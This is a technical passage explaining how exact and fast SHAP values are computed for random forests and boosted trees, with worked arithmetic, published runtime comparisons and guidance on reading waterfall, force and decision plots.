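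The second way the explainer reduces computation is by considering, for each leaf, only the features on the path to it. Any other feature adds nothing to any coalition, so its value for that leaf is zero. Leaving it out doesn't change the other features' values, because their contributions are the same in every order with or without it. In a forest with 100 features, the path to a leaf eight splits below the top involves at most eight of them, so there are at most 256 subsets to consider instead of 2^100.

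When some features are unknown, the procedure divides the case among several leaves. The share that reaches a leaf is the product of one factor for each feature on the path to that leaf. If the feature is unknown, the factor is the fraction of training rows that took the branch towards the leaf. If the feature is known, the factor is 1 if the case takes that branch and 0 otherwise.

For the hot machine with high vibration, the shares are as follows:

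| Leaf | Leaf value | Nothing known | Temperature known | Vibration known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, high vibration | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 |
| hot, low vibration | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| normal temperature | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

At the first leaf, temperature raises the share from 0.4 to 0.8 if it is added first and from 0.5 to 1 if it is added second. The average increase is 0.45, and multiplying it by the leaf's value of 0.9 gives 0.405. Vibration raises the share by 0.1 if it is added first and by 0.2 if it is added second. The average is 0.15, which multiplied by 0.9 gives 0.135.

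At the second leaf, temperature raises the share by 0.1 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, because the high vibration has already ruled the leaf out. Multiplying the average, 0.05, by the leaf's value, 0.1, gives temperature a contribution of 0.005. Vibration lowers the share by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.2 if it comes second, so its contribution is −0.15 × 0.1 = −0.015.

The third leaf is on the branch for machines at normal temperature. Knowing that the machine is hot removes the leaf's share of 0.5, whether temperature or vibration is considered first, so temperature gets −0.05. Vibration gets 0 because it is not on the path to this leaf.

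| Leaf | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|
| hot, high vibration | 0.405 | 0.135 |
| hot, low vibration | 0.005 | −0.015 |
| normal temperature | −0.05 | 0 |
| **SHAP value** | **0.36** | **0.12** |

The machine ends up in the first leaf, but the other two leaves also contribute because they affect the expected output when a feature is unknown. A feature can therefore have a nonzero SHAP value even if the tree never checks it for that machine. For example, a machine with high vibration but normal temperature goes straight to the third leaf, but its vibration has a SHAP value of 0.04 because high vibration would raise the expected output if the temperature were unknown.

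Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, proved that something similar can happen in a model that uses one formula when a certain feature is negative and another when it is positive. They concluded that SHAP values are not truly local explanations, because features that appear only in the unused formula can still get credit. That credit helps explain why the output differs from the average, but an operator could easily misread it as a list of the features the model used.

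### Tracking the subsets by size

Listing the subsets is easy when the path to a leaf has two features, but with 20 features there are more than a million subsets for a single leaf. The fast algorithm groups the subsets by size and keeps one total for each group, which works because Shapley's formula gives all subsets of the same size the same weight.

Adding up subsets without separating them by size would give wrong answers. Suppose a leaf has a value of 1 and three features on its path, half of the training rows pass each split, and the case passes all three. A feature then adds 1/8 if it comes first, 1/4 if it comes second and 1/2 if it comes last. The average is about 0.292, and the three features together account for the whole difference between 1/8 and 1. But two subsets contain exactly one other feature, so weighting all subsets equally would count the 1/4 twice. Each feature would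 get about 0.281, and the total would be too small. Equal weighting gives the Banzhaf value, a known alternative in game theory, but it lacks efficiency.

The algorithm goes down the tree and keeps a list of the features on the current path. For each feature, it stores a zero fraction, which is the factor that applies when the feature is unknown, and a one fraction, which is the factor that applies when it is known. It also keeps the totals for the subset sizes.

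A step called EXTEND updates the totals when the path reaches a new feature. Every earlier subset produces two new ones. In one of them the new feature is unknown, so the size stays the same and the share is multiplied by the zero fraction. In the other the feature is known, so the size grows by one and the share is multiplied by the one fraction. On the way to the first factory leaf, the totals develop like this:

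| Path so far | No features known | One known | Two known |
|---|---|---|---|
| top of the tree | 1 | | |
| temperature | 0.5 | 1 | |
| temperature, vibration | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3 | 1 |

This is the same arithmetic as multiplying polynomials:

(0.5 + y)(0.8 + y) = 0.4 + 1.3y + y²

The power of y is the number of known features. Sarpong and Commey describe the totals as a polynomial in "coalition mass", and Yu and colleagues used such a polynomial to design a faster algorithm. The original EXTEND also includes Shapley's weights in the totals as it goes. At this leaf it multiplies the totals by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so it stores about 0.133, 0.217 and 0.333.

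At the leaf, Shapley's formula uses the totals for the subsets that exclude the feature being explained. UNWIND calculates these totals by reversing EXTEND for that feature, which amounts to dividing the polynomial by the feature's factor. The order of multiplication does not affect the product, so UNWIND can remove a feature from anywhere on the path.

Removing temperature leaves 0.8 + y. The remaining share is 0.8 when the vibration is unknown and 1 when it is known, and the average is 0.9. Temperature's own factor rises from 0.5 to 1 when it becomes known. Its contribution is therefore 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.405, where the last 0.9 is the leaf's value. Removing vibration leaves 0.5 + y, which has an average of 0.75, and the contribution is 0.75 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.135. In general:

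contribution = average share from the other features × (one fraction − zero fraction) × leaf value

Copying the pseudocode in the 2019 paper unchanged would introduce an error into a new implementation. Its EXTEND step divides by the length of the path before the new feature is added and, as printed, would give the empty subset a weight of zero after the first split. The UNWIND step divides by the length that includes the new feature, as do both steps in the 2017 version.

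### When a path splits on the same feature twice

Trees in a forest often split on the same feature several times along one path. Suppose the path to a leaf requires a temperature above 80 degrees at one split and above 95 at a later one, and that half of the training readings passed the first split and 40% of those passed the second.

Temperature still counts as one player, because knowing it determines the outcome of both splits. At the second split, the algorithm uses UNWIND to remove the earlier entry for temperature. It then multiplies the zero fractions, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and uses EXTEND to add a single combined entry. For a machine at 85 degrees, the one fraction becomes 0 because the machine fails the second split's test, and it stays 0 at any later split on temperature. If the algorithm kept separate entries, it would include impossible subsets in which the temperature is known at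 one split and unknown at the other.

### The cost

Each call to EXTEND or UNWIND goes through the path once, which takes at most D steps in a tree of depth D. At a leaf, UNWIND runs once for every feature on the path, so the work per leaf grows as D². For T trees with up to L leaves each, the total work is O(TLD²).

For a forest of 100 trees, each with 1,000 leaves and a depth of 15, trained on 30 features, brute force needs about 10^14 steps per prediction and the fast algorithm about 22 million, leaving out constant factors. The fast algorithm's bound on running time doesn't depend on the number of features, although the explainer still needs memory for one SHAP value per feature. Forests grown without a depth limit have many leaves and long paths, so explaining them can still be slow.

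### Interventional values, one pair of rows at a time

The interventional version ignores the training counts. It compares the row being explained with one background row at a time and averages the results over all the background rows. Lundberg and colleagues published the algorithm without a proof, which Laberge and Pequignot supplied in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022).

For each pair, known features take their values from the explained row and unknown features take theirs from the background row. Every subset therefore produces one mixed row, which ends up in one leaf. Whether any mixed row can reach a given leaf depends on the splits along its path:

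- If both rows pass a split, the split makes no difference.
- If neither row passes, no mixture of the two can reach the leaf.
- If only the explained row passes, the feature must be known.
- If only the background row passes, the feature must be unknown.

A leaf is also out of reach if one split requires a feature to be known and another requires the same feature to be unknown. Otherwise, exactly one combination of the features that matter leads to the leaf. If a features must be known and b features must be unknown, the contributions are:

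each feature that must be known: + leaf value × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

each feature that must be unknown: − leaf value × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

The first fraction is the share of orders in which the feature completes the required group before any of the b features has joined. The mixed row then reaches the leaf, and the game gains the leaf's value. The second fraction is the share of orders in which the feature is the first of the b features to join after the group is complete, which diverts the row to another leaf.

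We can compare the hot machine with high vibration to a normal machine with low vibration. The leaf for hot machines with high vibration is reached only when both features are known, so each gets 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. The leaf for hot machines with low vibration is reached only when temperature is known and vibration is unknown, so temperature gets 0.05 and vibration gets −0.05. The leaf for normal machines is reached only when temperature is unknown, so temperature gets −0.1. In total, each feature gets 0.4.

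| Background row | Number of rows | Temperature | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, high vibration | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| hot, low vibration | 10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| normal, high vibration | 10 | 0.8 | 0 |
| normal, low vibration | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **average** | **100** | **0.24** | **0.24** |

The algorithm doesn't have to test every leaf. Where both rows take the same branch, it follows that branch and ignores the other. The first time the rows diverge on a feature, it explores both branches and records which row supplied the feature's value on each. If they diverge on that feature again at a later split, it follows the row that supplied the value before. This rule handles repeated features, so the algorithm doesn't need UNWIND.

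At each leaf, the algorithm calculates one positive and one negative contribution. It passes them up the tree and, at each split, assigns the right one to the feature used there. The work per node is constant, so the total work for R background rows is O(TRL). Tree depth is no longer a separate factor, but the explainer has to repeat the calculation for every background row.

Laberge and Pequignot also adapted the method to categorical features that developers have encoded as several columns. Their Partition-TreeSHAP records the categorical feature instead of the individual column when the two rows take different branches, so it treats the whole feature as one player from the start.

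### What "exact" means

Sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP can give slightly different values each time they run. The tree explainer includes every subset of features, so its values have no sampling error. Lundberg and colleagues validated their open-source code for path-dependent values by comparing its output with brute-force calculations on thousands of random models and data sets with fewer than 15 features.

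The tree explainer's values are exact for the chosen value function. Interventional values are exact for the background rows the user supplied, but if those rows are a sample from a larger population, the values are only estimates for that population. The mean squared error of these estimates typically falls in inverse proportion to the number of rows (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*).

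Path-dependent values are exact for the averages computed from the tree's training counts, but they often differ greatly from the values that the true conditional expectation would give, which the 2018 paper set out to estimate. Amoukou and colleagues traced the error to the assumption that the branch probabilities at a split depend only on the earlier splits on the path. That assumption is why the factory calculation gives 0.5 instead of 0.74 when only the vibration is known.

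More data would not correct this, because a million readings in the same proportions would give the same 0.5. Filom and colleagues showed that, in general, path-dependent values approach neither the interventional nor the conditional values as the training set grows.

They also constructed two trees that make identical predictions but whose most important features, by path-dependent value, differ for at least 27% of the data. The two trees score almost equally well on the measures that training algorithms use to choose a first split, so small differences in the training data could decide which one a developer gets. Even so, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes path-dependent values as the most widely used in practice because they are efficient to compute.

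Amoukou and colleagues proposed two better estimators of conditional values for trees. The Discrete estimator divides each continuous feature into ten bins and counts the training rows that match the case on the known features. In the factory, where both features are already categories, this gives the correct 0.74. With many features, though, few rows may match. The Leaf estimator counts all the rows whose known features fall within the leaf's limits, even if their values differ from the case's. It then rescales the leaves' shares to add up to 1. For the hot machine with high vibration, the Leaf estimator gives an output of about 0.59 when only the vibration is known. The resulting SHAP values, about 0.31 for temperature and 0.17 for vibration, are still biased, but they are closer to the true conditional values of 0.24 and 0.24 than the path-dependent values of 0.36 and 0.12 are.

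Amoukou and colleagues tested the Leaf estimator on a random forest trained on 10,000 simulated rows with five features, each correlated with the others at 0.7. Because they knew the distribution of the data, they could calculate the true conditional values. For each of 1,000 new cases, they expressed the error in each feature's value as a fraction of the true value and added up the five fractions. The average total was 3.31 for path-dependent values and 0.90 for the Leaf estimator. Path-dependent values did well when the features were independent, but did worse than the Leaf estimator as the correlation increased.

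The improvement matters only to users who want conditional values, and it makes the calculation slower. The Leaf estimator's running time grows exponentially with tree depth in the worst case. Amoukou and colleagues considered this acceptable because trees are rarely more than ten levels deep in practice, but scikit-learn's default forests have no depth limit and can grow much deeper.

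## How long it takes on a random forest, and how to shorten it

Explaining one prediction of a random forest usually takes a fraction of a second, but explaining millions can take days. The original path-dependent algorithm takes time proportional to TLD², for T trees with L leaves and depth D, and both L and D tend to be large in forests. A forest averages trees that each have to classify reasonably well alone, so developers usually let them grow deeper than boosted trees. Boosting can use shallow trees because each one only corrects the errors of those before it, and XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6.

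In *Fast TreeSHAP*, Yang (2021) measured how tree depth affects explanation time for forests of 100 trees. The table shows how long the SHAP library took on one processor core to explain 10,000 rows of Adult, a public data set with 48,842 rows. The leaf counts are calculated from Yang's memory figures.

| Maximum depth | Leaves in the largest tree | Time for 10,000 rows | Time per row |
|---|---|---|---|
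| 4 | 16 | 2.4 s | 0.24 ms |
| 8 | 184 | 61 s | 6.1 ms |
| 12 | about 800 | 480 s | 48 ms |
| 16 | about 1,900 | 1,806 s | 181 ms |

Doubling the depth from 8 to 16 made the explanations 30 times slower, less than the factor of about 42 that the formula predicts. The slowdown would be greater if the number of leaves doubled with every level, but many branches stop early because they run out of rows to split.

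Depth seems to matter more than the type of ensemble. Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2022), in *GPUTreeShap*, explained 10,000 rows of the same data set with an XGBoost model that also had 100 trees and a maximum depth of 8. XGBoost's version of the original algorithm took 1.14 seconds on 40 cores, or about 46 seconds of processor time, compared with 61 seconds for Yang's forest. The processors differed, so the two times are about as close as one could expect.

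### A measurement on network traffic

In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) compared how long it takes to explain models that separate attacks from harmless traffic in networks of connected devices. The data came from CICIoT2023, a public dataset covering 105 devices and 33 types of attack. More than half of its 46.8 million rows were exact duplicates, which Tolay removed so that identical rows could not appear in both the training and the test data. Tolay then trained a single decision tree, a random forest and an XGBoost model on the same 5 million rows with 39 features.

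The three models were 98.1% to 98.4% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless rows. Their false-alarm rates and explanation times differed much more. Tolay measured the explanation times on a ten-core computer, with one run per model over all 5,000 rows.

| Model | Trees | Maximum depth | False alarms | Time for 5,000 rows | Time per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1 | 20 | 0.97% | 5.6 s | 1.13 ms |
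| Random forest | 150 | 20 | 0.23% | 700.8 s | 140 ms |
| XGBoost | 300 | 8 | 0.46% | 1.47 s | 0.29 ms |

The forest gave the fewest false alarms, which matters because analysts have to investigate each one, but its explanations took 476 times as long as XGBoost's. The forest predicted the same 5,000 rows in only 0.025 seconds. At these speeds, explaining all 3.1 million rows of the larger test set would take about 120 hours for the forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost. One forest explanation took 0.13 seconds, so an analyst who opens a single alert would hardly notice the difference.

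The forest's measured time of 140 milliseconds per row is plausible. If each of its 150 trees took as long as the single decision tree (1.13 milliseconds), a row would take about 170 milliseconds, which is close to the measured time.

The gap in running time between the forest and XGBoost is harder to explain. The forest has half as many trees, but they are 2.5 times as deep, so the formula gives a factor of 0.5 × 2.5² ≈ 3 before counting leaves. The remaining factor of about 150 must come from the number of leaves and from differences in the code. The saved forest takes up about 150 kilobytes per tree and the XGBoost model about 3, which suggests that the forest's trees have about 50 times as many leaves. That would leave a factor of three for the code. This is a rough guess, because the two libraries store trees in different formats.

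The code probably matters. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, when the tree explainer has no background data, it passes XGBoost models to XGBoost's own code. That code divides the rows among the processor's cores. In Tolay's forest timings, the time per row was slightly higher for 5,000 rows than for one, so they show no sign of this division. Tolay also used XGBoost 3.4, and Wettenstein and colleagues had said that their faster algorithm, Quadrature-TreeSHAP, would be in the first release after 3.2.

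If XGBoost benefited fully from ten cores and from the new algorithm's typical speed-up of about four, the code would account for a factor of 40 in the time difference. Explaining a random forest with equally good code would still take about 12 times as long as explaining the XGBoost model.

### Faster path-dependent values

Fast TreeSHAP has two versions. Version 1 skips work that cannot affect the result. If a case fails a leaf's condition on a feature, every subset in which that feature is known has a share of zero at that leaf, but the original algorithm processes those subsets anyway. A case fails about half the conditions on a typical path, so Yang expected that skipping these subsets would cut the running time to a quarter. On real forests the calculation became only 1.1 to 1.6 times faster, probably because other steps also take time.

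The average that UNWIND produces at a leaf depends only on which conditions the row meets. With D features on the path there are 2^D possible combinations, so version 2 calculates the average for each combination once, stores the results in a table and looks up the right one for each row. This removes one factor of D from the time per row. On forests, version 2 was 1.1 to 3.0 times faster than the original, and up to 3.2 times faster for new rows once the tables existed.

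The size of the tables limits how deep the trees can be. At depth 16, a single tree's table took up to 1.76 gigabytes. By Yang's formulas, a tree of depth 20 with 1,000 leaves would need about 8 gigabytes, and building the table would save time only when explaining more than about 100,000 rows.

Linear TreeSHAP, by Yu and colleagues, removes the same factor of D without such a table. Neighbouring leaves share most of their path, so the algorithm adds up the polynomials of all the leaves below a split and does the division for that split once. It stores each polynomial as its values at a fixed set of points, which makes adding, multiplying and dividing fast. In single-core tests at depths from 2 to 18, it was faster than the original TreeSHAP and both versions of Fast TreeSHAP. However, Wettenstein and colleagues warn that it is numerically unstable, so small rounding errors can grow into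 large ones.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP avoids this problem by calculating the Shapley value differently. It uses the fact that a feature's Shapley value is its expected contribution when each other feature is independently known with probability p, averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1.

In the earlier example, the leaf has a value of 1 and three features, half of the training rows pass each split, and the case passes all three. The two other features give an expected share of (0.5 + 0.5p)², which averages 0.583 as p goes from 0 to 1. Knowing the feature of interest raises its factor from 0.5 to 1, so its contribution is 0.583 × 0.5 = 0.292, as before. Using only p = 0.5 would give 0.281, the Banzhaf value.

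The algorithm calculates the average from eight fixed values of p. With suitable weights, these give the exact answer for paths with up to 16 different features. On longer paths, Wettenstein and colleagues found no practical benefit from using more values. The work per node therefore no longer depends on depth, and the total work for each row is proportional to the number of nodes.

On 12 XGBoost models, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was between 1.06 and 10.6 times faster than the original algorithm, with a median of 3.8. It also remained accurate in very deep trees. In one test, the original algorithm became unstable beyond depth 32, and its values no longer added up to the prediction. Developers who leave tree depth unlimited in scikit-learn should check for this.

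GPUTreeSHAP runs the original arithmetic on a graphics processor, which can do thousands of similar calculations at once. It separates the trees into paths, merges repeated splits on a feature into a single range, and gives each feature on a path its own thread. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, and each path must fit in one group, so the method cannot handle trees deeper than 32 levels.

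On medium and large XGBoost models, one GPU computed SHAP values for 10,000 rows 13 to 19 times faster than 40 CPU cores. For fewer than about 200 rows, the CPU cores were faster on the model that Mitchell and colleagues tested. A GPU is therefore better suited to overnight batches than to single explanations that an operator is waiting for.

### Faster interventional values

The original interventional algorithm compares every explained row with every background row. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) introduced WOODELF, an algorithm that avoids most of these comparisons. For each leaf, it records which of the conditions on the path to that leaf each background row meets. Rows with the same pattern have the same effect at that leaf, so the algorithm only needs to count them. At the factory leaf for hot machines with high vibration, the 100 background readings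 have four patterns: 40 meet both conditions, 10 meet only the temperature condition, 10 meet only the vibration condition, and 40 meet neither.

WOODELF then calculates the contributions for every pattern that an explained row could have, and looks up the result for each row. The running time grows with the number of explained rows plus the number of background rows, instead of with their product. Nadel and Wettenstein explained 3 million rows of network traffic against 5 million background rows, using an XGBoost model of 100 trees with depth 6. This took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method.

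Nadel and Wettenstein estimated that the SHAP library would have needed eight years. Few users would face such a wait because, as they point out, the library uses only 100 rows of a larger background set. WOODELF's main advantage is that it makes large background sets practical. It can also compute path-dependent values, which took 96 seconds on the same data, compared with 51 minutes for the library.

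WOODELF scales poorly with tree depth. For each condition on a path, three cases can contribute: both rows meet it, only the explained row does, or only the background row does. A path with D conditions therefore has 3^D combinations, which is 729 at depth 6 but 3.5 billion at depth 20.

*WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces the number of stored values to 2^D, about a million at depth 20. It shows that the contribution when both rows meet a condition is the sum of the contributions in the other two cases, so the algorithm can reconstruct it when needed. The algorithm also merges repeated splits on the same feature and works on one leaf at a time to save memory.

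The tests of WOODELF-HD used 118,108 payment transactions, 472,432 background rows and LightGBM models of 100 trees. At depth 12, it took 104 seconds and was 33 times faster than the original WOODELF. At depth 15, it was 162 times faster than the best earlier method. At depth 21, it took three hours on an ordinary processor and 12 minutes on a graphics processor, while the older methods ran out of memory on a machine with 50 gigabytes. For path-dependent values, the SHAP library was faster than WOODELF-HD from depth 21 onwards.

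| Method | Value function | Depth | Models in the published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast TreeSHAP v1 | path-dependent | no extra limit | random forests, XGBoost |
| Fast TreeSHAP v2 | path-dependent | up to about 16 | random forests, XGBoost |
| Linear TreeSHAP | path-dependent | tested up to 18 | decision trees |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | path-dependent | tested up to 52 | XGBoost |
| GPUTreeSHAP | path-dependent | up to 32 | XGBoost |
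| WOODELF | both | up to about 12 | XGBoost |
| WOODELF-HD | both | up to 21 with 50 GB of memory | LightGBM |

For scikit-learn forests, the choice is narrower than the table suggests. Quadrature-TreeSHAP is built into XGBoost, so it does not speed up the SHAP library's work on a scikit-learn model. GPUTreeSHAP can, because Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker note that the SHAP library also supports it. However, its published tests cover only XGBoost models, and forests without a depth limit may exceed its 32-level maximum. Fast TreeSHAP has the best evidence. Yang added it to the SHAP library's code and tested it mainly on forests, where its values matched the original's to about 13 decimal places. WOODELF and WOODELF-HD are available in one Python package, but their published tests do not include scikit-learn forests, so anyone using them on such a forest should first compare some values with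 those of the ordinary tree explainer.

A simpler fix is to split the rows among several processes, because each row can be explained independently. Mitchell and colleagues found that the speed of XGBoost's explanations rose roughly in proportion to the number of cores. With ten processes, Tolay's 700 seconds might fall to little more than 70.

### Making the calculation smaller

Limiting the depth of the trees saves the most time. Explaining Yang's forest was 30 times faster at depth 8 than at depth 16. Requiring more training rows per leaf also helps, and halving the number of trees roughly halves the time. These changes produce a different model, though, so developers have to measure its accuracy and false alarms again. Replacing Tolay's forest with the single tree would make explanations 124 times faster but produce four times as many false alarms.

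Using fewer background rows makes interventional values faster to compute but increases their sampling error. Path-dependent values need no background rows, but they mean something different and may not be faster. Computing time grows with the number of background rows for interventional values and with D² for path-dependent values. At depth 20, D² is 400, so interventional values with 100 background rows could be faster. The formulas leave out constant factors, so it is worth timing both on a few rows.

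The tree explainer has an approximate mode, which uses Saabas's shortcut of considering only one order of the features. Its running time grows with TD instead of TLD², but the values lose the consistency of Shapley values. For a factory machine with normal temperature and high vibration, the approximate mode gives −0.32 to temperature and 0 to vibration, while the path-dependent SHAP values are −0.36 and 0.04. Both pairs add up to the same prediction, so an additivity check cannot reveal the difference. The approximate mode may be good enough for a first look at a large data set, but operators should not see its numbers labelled as SHAP values.

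### Explaining only some predictions

A system can also compute explanations only when someone needs them. Tolay tested several rules for choosing which predictions to explain, and measured how much work each rule saved and what share of missed attacks (those the model classified as harmless) it would explain.

Explaining only predicted attacks saved about 51% of the work on the balanced test set. It covered none of the missed attacks, because a missed attack is one the model classified as harmless. Explaining only uncertain predictions, with an attack probability between 0.4 and 0.6, saved more than 99.5% of the work but covered almost no attacks. Combining the two rules covered only a small fraction of the missed attacks, because the model had confidently classified most of them as harmless.

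Tolay therefore tried a lower threshold. The rule was to explain all predicted attacks, plus any other row whose attack probability exceeded a threshold chosen on separate validation data to cover about 95% of the missed attacks. For the forest, this threshold was only 0.011. On the balanced test set, the rule covered 95.1% of the forest's missed attacks and reduced the work by 22.6%. Aiming for 90% coverage reduced the work by 31.2%.

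On the original test set, where about 95% of the rows were attacks, the 95% rule saved only 2.5%. Most real networks carry mostly harmless traffic, which changes how the rules compare. Based on Tolay's figures, the 95% rule selects about 55% of harmless rows for explanation. If 1% of the traffic were attacks and the harmless traffic resembled Tolay's, the rule would still select about 55% of all rows, while explaining only predicted attacks would cover about 1.2%.

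Even if a rule covers a missed attack, the model still classifies the row as harmless, and the explanation helps only if an analyst has a reason to read it. Tolay did not test the rules with analysts. A team that investigates alerts probably needs to explain only the predicted attacks, provided that the system stores the other rows and the version of the model that classified them. If the team later discovers a missed attack, it can compute the explanation then, in a fraction of a second.

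## Reading the explanation of a single prediction

The explanation of one prediction consists of a base value and one SHAP value per feature. For the hot machine with high vibration, using interventional values and comparing with all 100 readings, the base value is 0.42 and both SHAP values are 0.24. The SHAP library can plot these values in three main ways.

### Waterfall, force and decision plots

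A waterfall plot gives each feature a row, with the largest contributions at the top. It starts from the base value at the bottom. Each row then adds a bar, red if the feature raises the output and blue if it lowers it, and the top bar ends at the prediction. For the hot machine, one bar runs from 0.42 to 0.66 and the other from 0.66 to 0.90. Someone could read the plot aloud like this:

"The model gives this machine a 90% probability of failure. The average over all 100 readings is 42%. The high temperature and the high vibration each account for 24 of the 48 percentage points in between."

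The 0.66 in the middle is only a running total, not the model's average output when just one of the two features is known, which is 0.5. The rows are sorted by the size of the contributions, not by the order in which a tree checks the features.

By default, the plot has at most ten rows, according to SHAP's *waterfall plot* tutorial. If there are more than ten features, the library adds up the smallest contributions in the bottom row, where positive and negative ones can cancel.

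A force plot lays the same bars end to end along a single line. Red bars on the left push the output up, blue bars on the right push it down, and they meet at the prediction. This saves space, but by default SHAP labels only the features whose absolute contribution exceeds 5% of the sum of all absolute contributions.

A decision plot draws each prediction as a line that starts at the base value at the bottom, moves left or right at each feature, and reaches the prediction at the top. Several cases can share one plot, so a technician could see where a failing machine's line separates from those of its neighbours. The plot shows 20 features by default. The library orders them by their importance for the cases shown, so the same machine's line can look different in two plots unless the developer fixes the order.

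SHAP also lets developers start the lines at another value, such as the threshold for an alarm. If the hot machine's line starts at 0.5, the start and the prediction differ by only 0.4, but the two contributions of 0.24 add up to 0.48, so the plot cannot show the original SHAP values. Recomputing the values with machines near the threshold as background data is a better way to find out what distinguishes a machine from them.

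Code copied from a tutorial on boosted trees often sets the plot's "link" option to "logit", which converts log-odds into probabilities. A scikit-learn forest already outputs probabilities, so this setting would wrongly show the machine's 0.90 as 0.71.

### A real forest's predictions

In *Machine learning-based risk prediction model for postoperative abdominal distension after spinal surgery*, a random forest estimates the risk of a swollen abdomen after an operation. Its base value is 0.111. For a patient near the 90th percentile of predicted risk, the forest's output was 0.187, and the tree explainer gave these main contributions:

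- patient-controlled analgesia, a pump with which patients give themselves pain relief: +0.049
- a surgical drain: +0.030
- the sodium level: +0.016
- the potassium level and one other feature: −0.026 together

These add up to 0.069, and the remaining 0.007 of the gap comes from features that the paper does not list. The patient's estimated risk is 18.7%, which is 7.6 percentage points above the average, and the pump accounts for 4.9 of those points. Even for this relatively high-risk patient, the complication is unlikely according to the forest's estimate.

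A patient near the 10th percentile had an estimated risk of 0.042. Having no pump contributed −0.037 to this estimate, and having no drain contributed −0.015. The absence of something can contribute as much as its presence because SHAP values are relative to an average over patients, some of whom had a pump or a drain.

### A share of a gap

A SHAP value is a feature's share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction for the background data. A full reading therefore includes the output, the background data and the unit as well as the feature.

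A feature's "share" is not a percentage between 0 and 100. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* explains a random forest that predicts survival on the *Titanic*. The chapter estimated its SHAP values from 25 random orders of the features, but the values have the same form as the tree explainer's. The passengers in the chapter include an eight-year-old boy and a 47-year-old man, both in first class.

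| | Boy, 8 | Man, 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Age | +0.253 | −0.060 |
| First class | +0.025 | +0.159 |
| Male | −0.094 | −0.127 |
| Fare (72 and 25) | +0.014 | +0.002 |
| Port (Southampton and Cherbourg) | −0.003 | +0.051 |
| No parents or children aboard | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| No siblings or spouse aboard | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| **Predicted chance of survival** | **0.422** | **0.246** |

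The boy's age contributes 0.253, which is 135% of the 0.187 gap, because other features lower the prediction. The man's prediction is almost the same as the average because large contributions nearly cancel. A force plot for the boy would label only his age, sex and class.

### Changing the comparison

Sarpong and Commey sum up the choice of reference as the question "Compared to what?" If the reference is a chosen group instead of all the readings, the explanation shows why the prediction differs from that group's average rather than the overall average. A fraud analyst might compare a suspicious payment with the same customer's earlier payments, so that anything usual for that customer would no longer get credit for the prediction.

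The comparison can even be with a single case. Suppose an alarm goes off for the hot machine with high vibration but not for the machine next to it, which is equally hot and has low vibration. With the neighbour as the only background row, temperature gets 0 and vibration gets 0.8, which clearly answers the technician's question.

Subtracting one machine's usual explanation from the other's gives a different answer. Compared with all 100 readings, the neighbour's SHAP values are 0.04 for temperature and −0.36 for vibration. The two explanations therefore differ by 0.20 for temperature and 0.60 for vibration. These differences add up to the correct total of 0.8, but part of that total is attributed to temperature even though the machines are equally hot. Temperature raises the output more when vibration is high, so its SHAP value differs between the machines. The same caution applies to comparing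 the pump's +0.049 for one surgical patient with its −0.037 for another.

### Common misreadings

A feature's SHAP value can differ from the effect of changing that feature, and confusing the two is the most tempting mistake. Vibration contributes 0.24 to the hot machine's predicted probability of 0.90, but returning the vibration to normal lowers the probability to 0.10, not to the 0.66 a technician might expect. Returning only the temperature to normal has the same effect, because the model predicts a high probability only when both readings are abnormal.

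A SHAP value can also overstate the effect of changing a feature. Suppose a second model gives a probability of 0.9 if the machine is hot, vibrates strongly or both, and 0.1 otherwise. The base value is (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.58. For the hot machine with high vibration, whichever feature comes first raises the output by 0.32 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a SHAP value of 0.16. Cooling the machine leaves the probability at 0.90 unless the vibration also returns to normal, although the SHAP value for temperature might suggest a drop to 0.74.

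| Model | Base value | SHAP value of each feature | Prediction | After correcting one sign | After correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both signs needed | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| either sign enough | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Developers can answer a what-if question better with the forest itself than with a SHAP explanation. They can change the reading and run the prediction again, which takes much less time than computing an explanation. The changed reading should still describe a machine that could exist.

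The sign of a SHAP value does not show which way to move the feature to raise the prediction either. In the waterfall tutorial, a boosted model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and a capital gain of $2,174 strongly lowers one person's predicted chance. SHAP values for many people show a more complicated pattern than capital gains simply counting against them, in which a small gain lowers the prediction more than no gain does. A waterfall plot of one person can't reveal this pattern, according to the SHAP documentation.

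A SHAP value also differs from a coefficient, which describes how a model responds to a feature in every case. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that for a linear model, the SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean. If the temperature coefficient is 0.01 per degree for every machine and the average temperature is 70 degrees, a machine at 80 degrees gets a SHAP value of +0.10, one at 60 gets −0.10, and one at 70 gets 0.

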